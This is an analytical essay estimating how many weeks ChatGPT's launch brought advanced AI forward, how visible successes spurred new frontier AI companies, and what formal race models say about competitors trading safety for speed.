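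Such a slowdown has some precedent. Epoch AI found that the compute used for the largest models of all kinds grew faster until about 2018, when growth slowed to roughly fourfold a year. One possible reason is that early researchers could scale up cheaply because their experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, until they needed large purpose-built clusters. Epoch AI isn't confident in this explanation. If it is right, the trend has already slowed once when the next step became expensive, and it could have done so again.

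This explanation works badly for 2023, because Google was then spending over $30 billion a year on capital expenditure and could have afforded a model like Gemini Ultra without an investment boom. It works much better for later years. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. It is hard to imagine investors providing that much for a technology that had never found a large market. The money may therefore have prevented a slowdown at the frontier, but nobody can measure that effect directly because the slowdown never happened.

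#### Perhaps the money went into serving users

Most of the early surge clearly didn't go into training frontier models. Running a model for hundreds of millions of people also takes many chips, and so does ranking posts on Instagram, which Meta does with its own large AI models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, less than a tenth of what Nvidia had sold that year. Even at the end of 2025, the five frontier developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, and part of that went to answering users' questions.

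The spread of AI use and chip ownership may have helped frontier developers later. Revenue from users pays for the next model, and developers can rent from the large stock of chips that others own. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Anthropic has rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI built for itself. This helps explain how training compute kept growing fivefold a year while chip sales grew only 2.5-fold. Developers trained for longer and used a larger share of the chips.

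OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share can't keep growing forever. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, they could keep quadrupling only if companies more than doubled their capital expenditure every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

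## How much sooner ChatGPT made advanced AI arrive

Christiano posted *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in January 2023, about eight weeks after ChatGPT launched. In the comments, he guessed that ChatGPT would make advanced AI arrive one to four weeks sooner, and Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks. Both estimates were little more than rough calculations, but their steps show what the answer depends on.

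### From $10 billion to a number of weeks

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities research, because it had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. Christiano thought this was far too much. He doubted that ChatGPT's reception had added $10 billion even to OpenAI's valuation, since investors were also paying for GPT-4, the coding model Codex and the image generator DALL-E. Habryka answered that he meant investment across the whole industry, including Google's internal budgets.

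Christiano also suspected that estimates like this one, taken together, would exceed the total variation in AI investment. Many other things had affected investment, including GPT-3, the existence of OpenAI and Google's early decision not to scale up its language models aggressively, and attributing $10 billion or more to each might make the sum too large. He asked Habryka how much investment there was and how much it varied.

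Habryka guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion. He thought it might vary by about half from year to year, and that about half of that variation, or $50–125 billion, depended on which products took off. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8–20% of that amount, which he thought was a fair share for by far the biggest AI product in years.

Christiano then dropped most of his objection, because he had not realised how broadly Habryka was counting and was "probably happy to agree" to $10 billion out of so large a total. He also corrected his earlier point about how effects add up. The variances of independent causes add, and each variance is proportional to the square of the effect. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent events could each have moved it by $10 billion (100 × 10² = 100²).

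Christiano guessed that a 2–5% rise in total investment ($10 billion on a base of $200–500 billion) would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the rise lasted only a year. He separately guessed that all the effects of OpenAI releasing ChatGPT, taken together, would bring AGI forward by one to four weeks. He said he hadn't thought about it much.

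Habryka accepted the 2–5% but thought these dollars did more harm than most, because a good part of the money would go directly toward AGI instead of applications. He therefore counted each dollar three to five times, which turns Christiano's one or two weeks into 3 to 10 weeks. His estimate rose to 8–16 weeks because he also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race, and assumed that the new investment would add to the total instead of displacing other investment. So about five weeks of his estimate come from possibilities that neither he nor Christiano tried to quantify.

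In February, after Reuters reported that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users, Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half. He may have raised it too far, because the user count came from Similarweb and was probably much too high.

### Whether RLHF made ChatGPT a hit

The argument about investment grew out of one about RLHF. Habryka called RLHF "approximately the only difference" between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He credited it with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which by his numbers meant advanced AI would arrive four to eight weeks sooner. Christiano replied that GPT-3.5 was significantly more capable than GPT-3, that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk to ordinary users, and that anyone could try it. He thought ChatGPT would have done about as well if OpenAI had simply trained it to imitate good dialogues instead of using RLHF.

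Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 doesn't settle this, because human ratings went into both. One commenter explained that OpenAI seems to have trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers that reviewers had rated highest, and used reinforcement learning only for text-davinci-003. The difference between the models, which Christiano thought was modest, therefore shows only roughly what reinforcement learning added to imitation, since OpenAI may have changed the training data as well.

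A few weeks later Habryka found what he took to be better evidence in Sydney, Microsoft's hostile chatbot. Some people guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka called the result "economically unviable". The reply was that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly. Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, which also had no RLHF, did not. Habryka agreed this was plausible but offered to bet that more imitation training would not fix Sydney.

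Another commenter guessed that RLHF improves good answers only a little but does much more to prevent terrible ones. That guess fits both the similar test scores and Sydney's behaviour. Companies care a great deal about terrible answers when they decide whether to release a chatbot, so Habryka was probably right that RLHF mattered commercially. But this affects only how much credit or blame for ChatGPT belongs to the people who developed RLHF, not how much sooner the launch made advanced AI arrive.

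### What would have happened without the launch

One commenter took the replaceability argument to its extreme, claiming that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work on it had done neither good nor harm. Christiano disagreed, writing that doing something sooner matters a lot and is the main effect anyone has in most of science and engineering. On this view, replaceability limits how long an effect lasts but doesn't cancel it.

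OpenAI released GPT-4 fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have set off the same boom by itself, then ChatGPT started the boom fifteen weeks early and made advanced AI arrive at most fifteen weeks sooner. Habryka's upper figure is about the same.

The true figure should be lower, because much of AI development would have happened without a boom. Nvidia had already designed the H100, and OpenAI had already trained GPT-4. In another discussion at about that time, Christiano suggested that making AI look a year more advanced might bring powerful AI forward by half a year, since building products, training people and improving chips all take time. At that rate, the estimate falls from fifteen weeks to seven or eight.

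The estimated speedup from ChatGPT shrinks further if investors would have caught up without it. Christiano expected people who had underrated AI to spend faster once they realized their mistake. If he was right, spending in 2024 might have been much the same with or without ChatGPT, and the launch would have added only some extra spending in early 2023. There is little sign that this extra spending was large. Nvidia's sales of computing power did not take off until that spring, after GPT-4 came out, although some customers may have ordered months earlier.

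This assumes that OpenAI would have released GPT-4 on schedule. If it had held back GPT-4 as well, the wait could have been far longer than fifteen weeks, because Anthropic was holding back Claude and Google had not opened LaMDA to the general public as a free chatbot. Arguments from replaceability generally have this weakness, since each of several developers can truthfully call itself replaceable even though AI would advance more slowly if they all held back. A delay at only one developer does little to slow the field. The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay in 2026 would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

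### A formula for pull-forward

Christiano didn't explain how he converted 2–5% into weeks, but he said the conversion depends on factors such as how fast investment was already growing, how quickly returns diminish and how much skilled people matter. A simple model gives similar numbers.

Suppose an event raises the inputs to AI progress by a fraction *f*, and they stay that much higher than they would otherwise have been. If inputs grow by a factor *G* each year anyway, they reach any given level earlier by

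**pull-forward in years = ln(1 + *f*) ÷ ln(*G*)**

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take a 5% rise in training compute, which for frontier models grows about fivefold a year. The logarithm of 1.05 is 0.049 and the logarithm of 5 is 1.61, so the pull-forward is 0.03 years, or 1.6 weeks. A 2% rise gives 0.6 weeks. These results are small because a field that grows fivefold a year gains another 5% in less than two weeks. The same rise would be worth more in a field that was growing slowly.

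This formula has no term for diminishing returns because the trend already reflects them. If each doubling of compute brings less improvement than the one before, that happens with or without the extra 5%.

They do matter for a temporary rise. If inputs are higher by a fraction *f* for *T* years and then return to their old path, advanced AI arrives roughly *e* × *f* × *T* years sooner, where *e* measures how strongly the pace of progress responds to inputs. If 10% more input made progress 10% faster, *e* would be 1, and 5% more input for one year would bring advanced AI forward by 2.6 weeks.

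But *e* is probably well below 1. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty, and finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores. On this scale, the best models improved at a roughly constant rate of about 0.55 units a year, while their training compute grew several-fold a year. If progress had sped up in proportion to compute, that rate would have risen sharply. If *e* is 0.3, the extra 5% for a year makes advanced AI arrive 0.8 weeks sooner, in line with Christiano's "less than a week".

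The table applies the formula for a lasting rise under different assumptions. Under Habryka's weighting, a 5% rise becomes a 20% rise if each added dollar counts four times.

| Assumption | 2% rise | 5% rise | 20% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress follows the big technology companies' capital expenditure, which grows 70% a year | 1.9 weeks | 4.8 weeks | 18 weeks |
| Progress follows training compute, which grows fivefold a year | 0.6 weeks | 1.6 weeks | 5.9 weeks |
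| Training compute grows fivefold, and algorithms improve sixfold a year regardless of money | 0.3 weeks | 0.7 weeks | 2.8 weeks |
| Algorithms improve regardless of money, and half the extra money goes to higher chip prices | 0.2 weeks | 0.4 weeks | 1.5 weeks |

#### Algorithms

Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Ho and colleagues estimate the gain at about sixfold a year. Combined with fivefold yearly growth in training compute, this is equivalent to multiplying compute by thirty each year. If algorithms would improve just as fast without the extra money, *G* is 30 instead of 5, and the pull-forward falls by more than half.

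Algorithms may account for even more of the progress than this. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithms have been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

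Money still matters, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which require chips and salaries. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If extra money speeds up algorithms as much as it enlarges training runs, a 5% rise again makes advanced AI arrive 1.6 weeks sooner. The actual figure is probably between 0.7 and 1.6 weeks, because some good ideas depend on a few people, and more money can't increase their number.

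#### Chip supply

When chips are scarce, extra investment brings advanced AI forward by less time, because buyers bid against one another for existing chips. If half the extra money goes to higher prices, the effect is about half as large. But high prices encourage manufacturers to build more factories, so a shortage may delay part of the effect rather than remove it. Frontier developers might even gain from a shortage if they can outbid everyone else.

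#### A change in the growth rate

The formula assumes that ChatGPT raised spending but did not change its growth rate. A change in the growth rate would matter much more. Suppose training compute would have grown only fourfold a year without ChatGPT, because investors had lost patience, but grew fivefold with it. A level of compute that now takes five years to reach would have taken about five years and ten months. Even if algorithms kept improving sixfold a year in both cases, the difference would still be about four months.

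This may be the best way to understand the small chance of a huge effect in Habryka's estimate. A one-in-ten chance that ChatGPT made advanced AI arrive ten months sooner adds about four weeks to the average speedup, as much as the top of Christiano's range. The chance should be fairly low, because GPT-4 would probably have kept investors interested, but even a low chance could matter more than the $10 billion.

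### How the guesses about investment turned out

Habryka's total for 2023 now looks much too high, and another commenter doubted it at the time. If four big technology companies each invested $50 billion in AI and spent two dollars on equipment for every dollar of salary, each could pay $300,000 a year to about 55,000 people, or between a quarter and half of its staff. The commenter guessed that the major companies would invest about $50 billion in total.

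Later figures are closer to the commenter's guess. Epoch AI's estimates imply that buyers spent very roughly $30 billion on Nvidia's main AI chips in 2023. Tech Brew reported that year that American AI start-ups had raised about $23 billion, whereas Habryka had guessed $100 billion for new companies worldwide. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $251 billion on capital expenditure of all kinds in 2024, so Habryka's range would have been a better guess for a year or two later.

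Out of a smaller total of $50 billion, $10 billion is 20%. If that rise lasted, the estimate based on training compute would be about six weeks instead of one or two. But Christiano had accepted the $10 billion figure only because the total was so broad, and the figure is harder to defend when the total is narrower. Spending on Nvidia's main AI chips rose by something like $20 billion between 2022 and 2023. If ChatGPT accounted for $10 billion of that, only half would be left for GPT-4, the H100 and everything else.

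Later spending was far larger than any of these numbers. The four companies plan to spend about $10 billion every five days in 2026. If ChatGPT brought the whole boom forward by even a few weeks, it moved far more than $10 billion. It is therefore better to ask, as Christiano suggests, how many dollars moved and by how long than to estimate a single sum. For the same reason, the launch date of a plausible substitute is more informative than any estimate of investment in 2023.

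The evidence suggests that ChatGPT made advanced AI arrive one to eight weeks sooner, with a small chance of several months. The figure can be near eight weeks only if, without ChatGPT, GPT-4 would have started the same boom fifteen weeks later and investors would never have caught up. It can be near one week only if they would have caught up quickly. Test scores can't narrow this range, because sixteen weeks of progress is only about 0.17 units on the scale that Ho and colleagues built, which is less than the uncertainty about a single year's progress. The gap between the original GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, is also 0.17 units.

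### Lost weeks and new competitors

Christiano thought that safety work is more useful when AI is closer to being dangerous, so losing a week early does less harm than losing one later. If faster progress now means slower progress later, people get back some of the lost time when it is more valuable. In his example, losing a year now and regaining half a year later does no net harm if later time is worth twice as much. He still thought that faster progress in 2023 was probably bad on balance, but less bad than the lost time alone would suggest.

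By the end of the exchange, Christiano and Habryka agreed that how many weeks sooner advanced AI would arrive might not be the main issue. Christiano guessed that new people entering the field mattered more. Habryka worried most about the number of competitors, and he thought Google and Microsoft were much less careful than the people then leading the frontier laboratories.

Small differences in time matter more between competitors than for the field as a whole. According to Ho and colleagues, the ten best models in late 2025 came from several companies and were within about 0.2 units of one another, or a little over four months of progress. In Bostrom's example, safety work takes six months. A developer with a year's lead would still have time for that work if the whole field moved forward by a few weeks, but not if a new competitor appeared four months behind.

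## New frontier developers founded after a visible success

Habryka's main worry about ChatGPT was that it would bring in more competitors. Google, Meta and Baidu were already large companies when they launched their chatbots, but OpenAI, Anthropic and several of the companies now trying to catch up with them began as start-ups.

### What a success gives a would-be founder

A success shows that the goal is reachable and worth paying for. After GPT-3 came out in 2020, researchers at Google, Meta and the big Chinese companies wanted to build similar models, but most of their managers didn't commit large budgets until ChatGPT was released. A Chinese AI researcher told a journalist in early 2023 that nobody in China would have given even a brilliant team $1 billion without a clear picture of what such a model would be good for.

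Investors became much more willing to fund new frontier developers. Anthropic (2021) announced a first funding round of $124 million in May 2021, when its founders were known mainly for their work on GPT-3 at OpenAI. Four years later, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, raised $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab, which was six months old and had no product (McKay, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab Raises $2B Seed Round*). Training a frontier model had become far more expensive by then, so Murati also needed more money.

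Success also leads companies to bid for the people who know how to repeat it. In a February 2016 message reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Greg Brockman listed what rivals were paying the researchers OpenAI wanted. One of those researchers, Andrew Tulloch, was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook. By early 2026, according to Low (2026), chief executives of the largest technology companies were offering more than $300 million to hire AI experts. By then, Tulloch had co-founded Thinking Machines and left it for Meta.

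High pay for well-known researchers reflects a demand that lets a founder raise money by recruiting a few of them, but it also makes them hard to keep. On the day OpenAI launched, Sam Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers". The next day, OpenAI raised its founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000.

Founders can also copy methods. OpenAI published papers on GPT-3 and on "scaling laws", which describe how language models improve with more data and compute. Ilya Sutskever, its research director, had written in 2016 that sharing everything was the right strategy for a while because it helped with recruitment. Meta's language model Llama leaked in 2023. Leading developers have since published less, so founders increasingly bring the methods with them from previous jobs. Two of the three founders of the French company Mistral had worked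 on Llama at Meta.

### Who founded the new developers

The table lists the best-known new developers and the largest entrants of 2026. It gives the founders' stated purposes, which may not have been their only motives.

| Developer | Founded | Founders and where they came from | First funding | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2015 | Altman (Y Combinator), Elon Musk (Tesla, SpaceX), Brockman (Stripe), Sutskever (Google) and others | $1 billion pledged | Put a good outcome for everyone above self-interest |
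| Anthropic | Early 2021 | Dario and Daniela Amodei and others (OpenAI) | $124 million | Build reliable AI that people can steer |
| xAI | March 2023 | Musk, with researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere | About $135 million by December 2023 | Understand the universe |
| Moonshot AI | March 2023 | Yang Zhilin (academic research, Google, Meta) and others | About $60 million | Build artificial general intelligence, starting with models that handle long texts |
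| Mistral | April 2023 | Arthur Mensch (DeepMind), Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix (Meta) | €105 million | Offer open models and a European alternative |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | Liang Wenfeng (the hedge fund High-Flyer) | High-Flyer's own money | Research artificial general intelligence |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | Sutskever and Daniel Levy (OpenAI), Daniel Gross (formerly Apple) | $1 billion | Build safe superintelligence and no other product |
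| Thinking Machines | Early 2025 | Murati and others (mostly OpenAI) | $2 billion | Make AI easier to understand and adapt |
| AMI Labs | Late 2025 | Yann LeCun (Meta) and others | $1.03 billion, March 2026 | Build AI that models the physical world |
| Ineffable Intelligence | November 2025 | David Silver (DeepMind) | $1.1 billion, April 2026 | Build AI that learns from its own experience |
| Discovery Loop | August 2026 | Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals (Google) | $1.2 billion, December 2026 | Automate research |

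OpenAI and Anthropic are at the frontier today, alongside Google. In May 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, more than OpenAI, according to Fortune's *Anthropic leapfrogs OpenAI with a record $965 billion valuation* (2026). In January Fortune (2026) called DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models competitive with those of the three leaders, though the best Chinese models still trail by some months. xAI had the largest known training run in mid-2025, but it has since rented a whole data centre to Anthropic. Mistral has a business but is not near the frontier. Safe Superintelligence is hard to judge, because it planned to release nothing until it reached its goal.

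None of the companies in the table founded after 2023 is among the leaders. Thinking Machines lost its co-founder Tulloch in October 2025 and two more, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, to OpenAI in January. Money is a problem even for companies that raise a billion dollars at once. Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion would last about eleven days at the rate Anthropic was spending on compute in the third quarter of 2026. The investment firm Radical Ventures counts more than 40 new AI laboratories that together raised $40 billion over three years, less than the $65 billion Anthropic raised in one round. Ashu Garg, an investor whom Low quotes, expects the "vast majority" of the new laboratories to end up with something only slightly better than what exists, which he considers failure.

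The newest entrants could speed up AI even without training the largest models, if they find better methods that others adopt. Discovery Loop has 43 employees and has run more than 5,000 automated loops in which AI agents try to improve its models and infrastructure, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean’s AI startup Discovery Loop raises US$1.2 billion* (2026). Google's parent company is one of its investors.

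### Demonstrations, disputes and cheap capital

A founder may start a company because of a recent demonstration of what AI can do, a quarrel inside an existing company, or readily available funding. These causes often overlap, but quarrels, unlike the other two, don't depend much on visible capabilities.

#### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's founders were reacting to Google's lead in AI, which they feared. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". OpenAI's founding announcement (OpenAI, 2015) described the recent successes of deep learning, the method behind modern AI. So demonstrations mattered, but mostly ones that specialists had noticed. DeepMind's program AlphaGo became famous for beating a Go champion only in March 2016, after OpenAI was founded.

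OpenAI's draft announcement put its funding at $100 million, but Musk told Brockman to say $1 billion because the smaller sum would sound "hopeless" next to Google's and Facebook's spending. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI says that as a non-profit it received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

Anthropic is the clearest case of a developer founded after a dispute. According to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, Dario Amodei and six senior colleagues resigned from OpenAI in late 2020, and seven more of its staff soon joined them. The Decoder reports that Amodei has since said he left because he no longer believed OpenAI's leaders were sincere, not because of technical disagreements. NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Dario Amodei Explains Why He Left Sam Altman's OpenAI* also gives his belief in scaling as a key reason. The two accounts are compatible, because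 someone who expects larger models to become very powerful has more reason to care who controls them.

GPT-3, which the public had barely noticed, probably strengthened that belief. Some of Anthropic's first backers, including Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, had ties to effective altruism, a movement that took catastrophic risks from AI seriously early on. Sam Bankman-Fried, who also had such ties, led its second round, in which his firm FTX invested $500 million. Anthropic would very likely have existed without any hit product.

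#### The class of 2023

Four developers in the table were founded within eight months of ChatGPT's launch, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. One was xAI. OpenAI says Musk had tried and failed to make it part of Tesla, and he left its board in 2018, five years before he founded xAI. ChatGPT best explains why he started the company in 2023, although the dispute explains why he wanted a rival to OpenAI.

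Mistral and Moonshot fit the argument about visible capabilities best. Their founders had the necessary skills before ChatGPT was released, and no public quarrel explains why they started their companies when they did. Mistral raised €105 million within weeks of its founding, before it had a product.

It is less clear whether ChatGPT's success led to DeepSeek's founding. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's AI chips before ChatGPT came out, so Liang already had the means and the interest. DeepSeek also took no outside money for three years, which rules out cheap capital as a cause. ChatGPT may have led Liang to turn an existing research effort into a company somewhat sooner.

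#### The later start-ups

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence seven months after he and three other members of OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, who returned within days. A dispute over safety or control is therefore the most likely reason he started the company, although he has said little about it. Murati did not cite such a dispute when she left OpenAI. The evidence that cheap capital contributed is much stronger in her case, since investors valued her company at $12 billion before it had a product.

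LeCun and Silver instead disagreed with the industry about how to build AI. LeCun has long argued that larger language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, and Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, wants systems that learn by trial and error and depend less on human text. Neither was trying to copy ChatGPT, but it is doubtful that either could have raised a billion dollars for an untested idea if other companies' chatbots had not made investors so eager. According to Fortune (2026), the seed round (first investor funding) for Silver's start-up, Ineffable, was the largest ever in Europe.

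Discovery Loop was founded both because AI agents can now do useful research and because money is plentiful. Stanciuc (2026), in *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*, reports that more than 200 individuals invested and that thousands of people applied for jobs within a day of its launch. Mirendil, a smaller company, has a similar aim. Its two founders had seen at Anthropic how AI could help build better AI. They left in December 2025, soon after the release of Claude Opus 4.5, and raised $200 million, according to The Next Web (2026).

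If this reading is right, ChatGPT helped create perhaps three developers that came near the frontier: xAI, Moonshot and, less certainly, DeepSeek. That is a meaningful increase in a field with so few leaders. But the strongest newcomer, Anthropic, grew out of disputes and was already training Claude before ChatGPT was released.

### Whether safety-minded companies should enter the race

OpenAI and Anthropic both presented themselves as safer than the companies they set out to rival. Critics answer that even a careful company adds to the competition, because it has to release impressive products to attract money and staff, and its rivals then have to respond.

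#### The estimate of three to five months

In a 2023 forum discussion, one critic guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought advanced AI three to five months closer over about nine months, mostly because the critic believed OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier in response to Anthropic. The critic argued that almost nobody else was close to OpenAI, since Google had not yet released anything as good. In the critic's view, OpenAI could have relaxed for longer without Anthropic and taken its time over new features, such as letting ChatGPT run code.

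According to Roose, fear of a rival like Anthropic helped speed up ChatGPT's launch, which gives the first step some support. But GPT-4 was already due in early 2023.

The next step is much weaker. The defender of careful companies in that discussion objected that releasing a product some months early doesn't bring transformative AI forward by as many months. Research would have continued in the meantime, and companies that were already rich could have gone at nearly full speed without a boom. The critic replied that the effects compound, because early products bring in money and talent that produce further advances. But compounding can't easily turn three months into more than three, because if every later step also happens three months sooner, the last one does too.

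The estimate also looks too high compared with the likely effect of ChatGPT itself, which was one to eight weeks, with a small chance of several months. If fear of Anthropic was half the reason for the early launch, Anthropic's share would be between half a week and four weeks.

#### Anthropic's effect since then

The 2023 estimate covers a period when Anthropic was small and had only just released a product. Anthropic's effect today could be much larger. In April 2026 it released a preview of Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws. Three people familiar with Liang's thinking told The Information that the release persuaded him to seek outside money for DeepSeek, which raised $7.4 billion in June. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek’s $7.4bn raise is one symptom of China’s AI cash surge* (2026), he had concluded that matching such models would take far more data and compute.

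This is unusually direct evidence that one developer's success led another to expand, and the first developer was the one most committed to avoiding a race. But the evidence depends on anonymous sources, and Mythos may have enlarged a plan that Liang was already considering. People were already discussing a DeepSeek round of at least $300 million in April, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. Investors were keen enough that most accepted a five-year lock-up and no voting rights. DeepSeek may still struggle to turn the money into better models because, as Semafor points out, it has limited access to American chips.

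#### What a careful competitor can offer

The main argument for entering the frontier is that safety researchers need frontier models to study. Amodei told Perrigo that the dangers of AI are "an empirical question" that people can answer only by building and examining powerful systems. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers identified millions of "features", patterns inside a version of Claude that correspond to particular concepts, and changed its behaviour by switching them on and off. Outsiders can't do this with a model they reach only through a chat window.

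This argument is stronger for 2026 than for 2021. Amodei himself thinks early models could teach researchers little about alignment. But a company that had waited until the models were worth studying would have found the frontier very expensive to reach. Anthropic may have had to accept the downsides of competing early to have useful access later. Larger developers could instead give outside researchers deep access to their models, which would provide much of the same benefit without adding another competitor, but nobody could count on them to agree.

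Supporters also expect a careful company to raise standards. Anthropic promised not to release models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies, which is evidence of influence. But all these promises were voluntary, and Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation in London, warned that they "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive".

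Critics think the profit motive also affects politics, because a company that needs investors will find it hard to say that everyone should stop, and so may oppose the rules that would slow it down most. The defender in the forum discussion replied that a rule that binds every developer need not hurt any one of them, and that large companies in other industries have supported such rules. Amodei's recent call to slow frontier development counts against the strongest version of the criticism.

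#### When a company enters

The harm from one more entrant should depend on how many close rivals already exist, a question that formal models of races examine. OpenAI entered when DeepMind had a long lead, so it had more power to start a race than anyone who came later. It did later start one. In 2022 Google had capable chatbots but was in no hurry to release them. By this standard, OpenAI's founding is the hardest to defend on safety grounds.

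The defender of careful companies had worried more in mid-2022 that they would speed up the field, and thought they would do less additional harm once ChatGPT had already set off a race. That is reasonable, but it means the argument for joining a race gets stronger as the race gets worse, and every new entrant can make it. A careful company that succeeds also makes the next one easier to fund. Radical Ventures, which co-led Discovery Loop's funding round and so has an interest in the idea, calls OpenAI and Anthropic "the existence proofs" for the new laboratories.

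## How competition reduces caution: the formal models

A new competitor adds to the danger mainly if its rivals respond by taking less care. Economists and political scientists have built simple mathematical models of how rivals might respond. Several of these models also include how much rivals know about one another, which a public launch changes directly. Their results conflict on whether that knowledge makes a race safer, mostly because they are based on different assumptions about what rivals can do with it.

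### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the precipice*, by Armstrong and colleagues, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. It chooses its level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the losers' precautions.

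A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The maximum *μ* determines how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When *μ* is small, all the teams are about equally capable, and any of them can get ahead by taking more risk. Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

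If two teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2 are randomly assigned capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, the outcome depends on what they know.

- **Neither team knows any capability, even its own.** Suppose both choose complete safety. A team that lowered *s* by 0.1 would raise its chance of winning by about five percentage points. But it would also accept a 10% chance of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it about as much. Neither team cuts its precautions, and there is no risk of disaster.
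- **Each team knows only its own capability.** In equilibrium each chooses *s* = *c* ÷ 2. The stronger team chooses 0.75 and wins, with a 25% risk of disaster.
- **Both teams know both capabilities.** The stronger team has a lead of 0.3. If it chose *s* = 0.5, the weaker team could win by choosing a little less than 0.2. With *e* = 1 the weaker team gets nothing from its rival's success, so it would rather take a chance of disaster above 80% than lose. The leader has to lower its own safety to 0.3, where its rival can't overtake it even with no precautions at all. The risk of disaster is 70%.

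In this last case, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Knowing the other team's capability therefore raises risk when the teams are close and lowers it when they are far apart. If the weaker team's capability were 0.4, a leader who knew this could choose complete safety, while one who knew only its own capability would still run a 25% risk.

The formulas also give the average risk over all the capabilities that chance might hand out. The table shows it for *μ* = 2.

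| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity never makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, but not if capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%. This is because only weak teams take risks in that case, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

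Knowing more about capabilities can also lower the risk. With two teams and both *e* and *μ* at 0.5, the risk is 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when each knows both. But the risk when teams know no capabilities, not even their own, is never higher than in either of the other two cases.

A launch like ChatGPT's could raise the risk in this model by attracting more teams and by showing them how close together they are. It could also raise *e* if second place starts to look much less valuable than first. The percentages mean little, since nobody has measured *μ* or *e* for AI companies.

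### Races that a small lead does not decide

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins, but in real research a team that is slightly behind can get lucky and finish first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add this luck to the model. In their version, two states compete, and a state's chance of winning rises smoothly with its lead. A parameter called decisiveness, *m*, determines how steeply it rises. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss. At *m* = 6 a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong and colleagues' version, in which the leader always wins.

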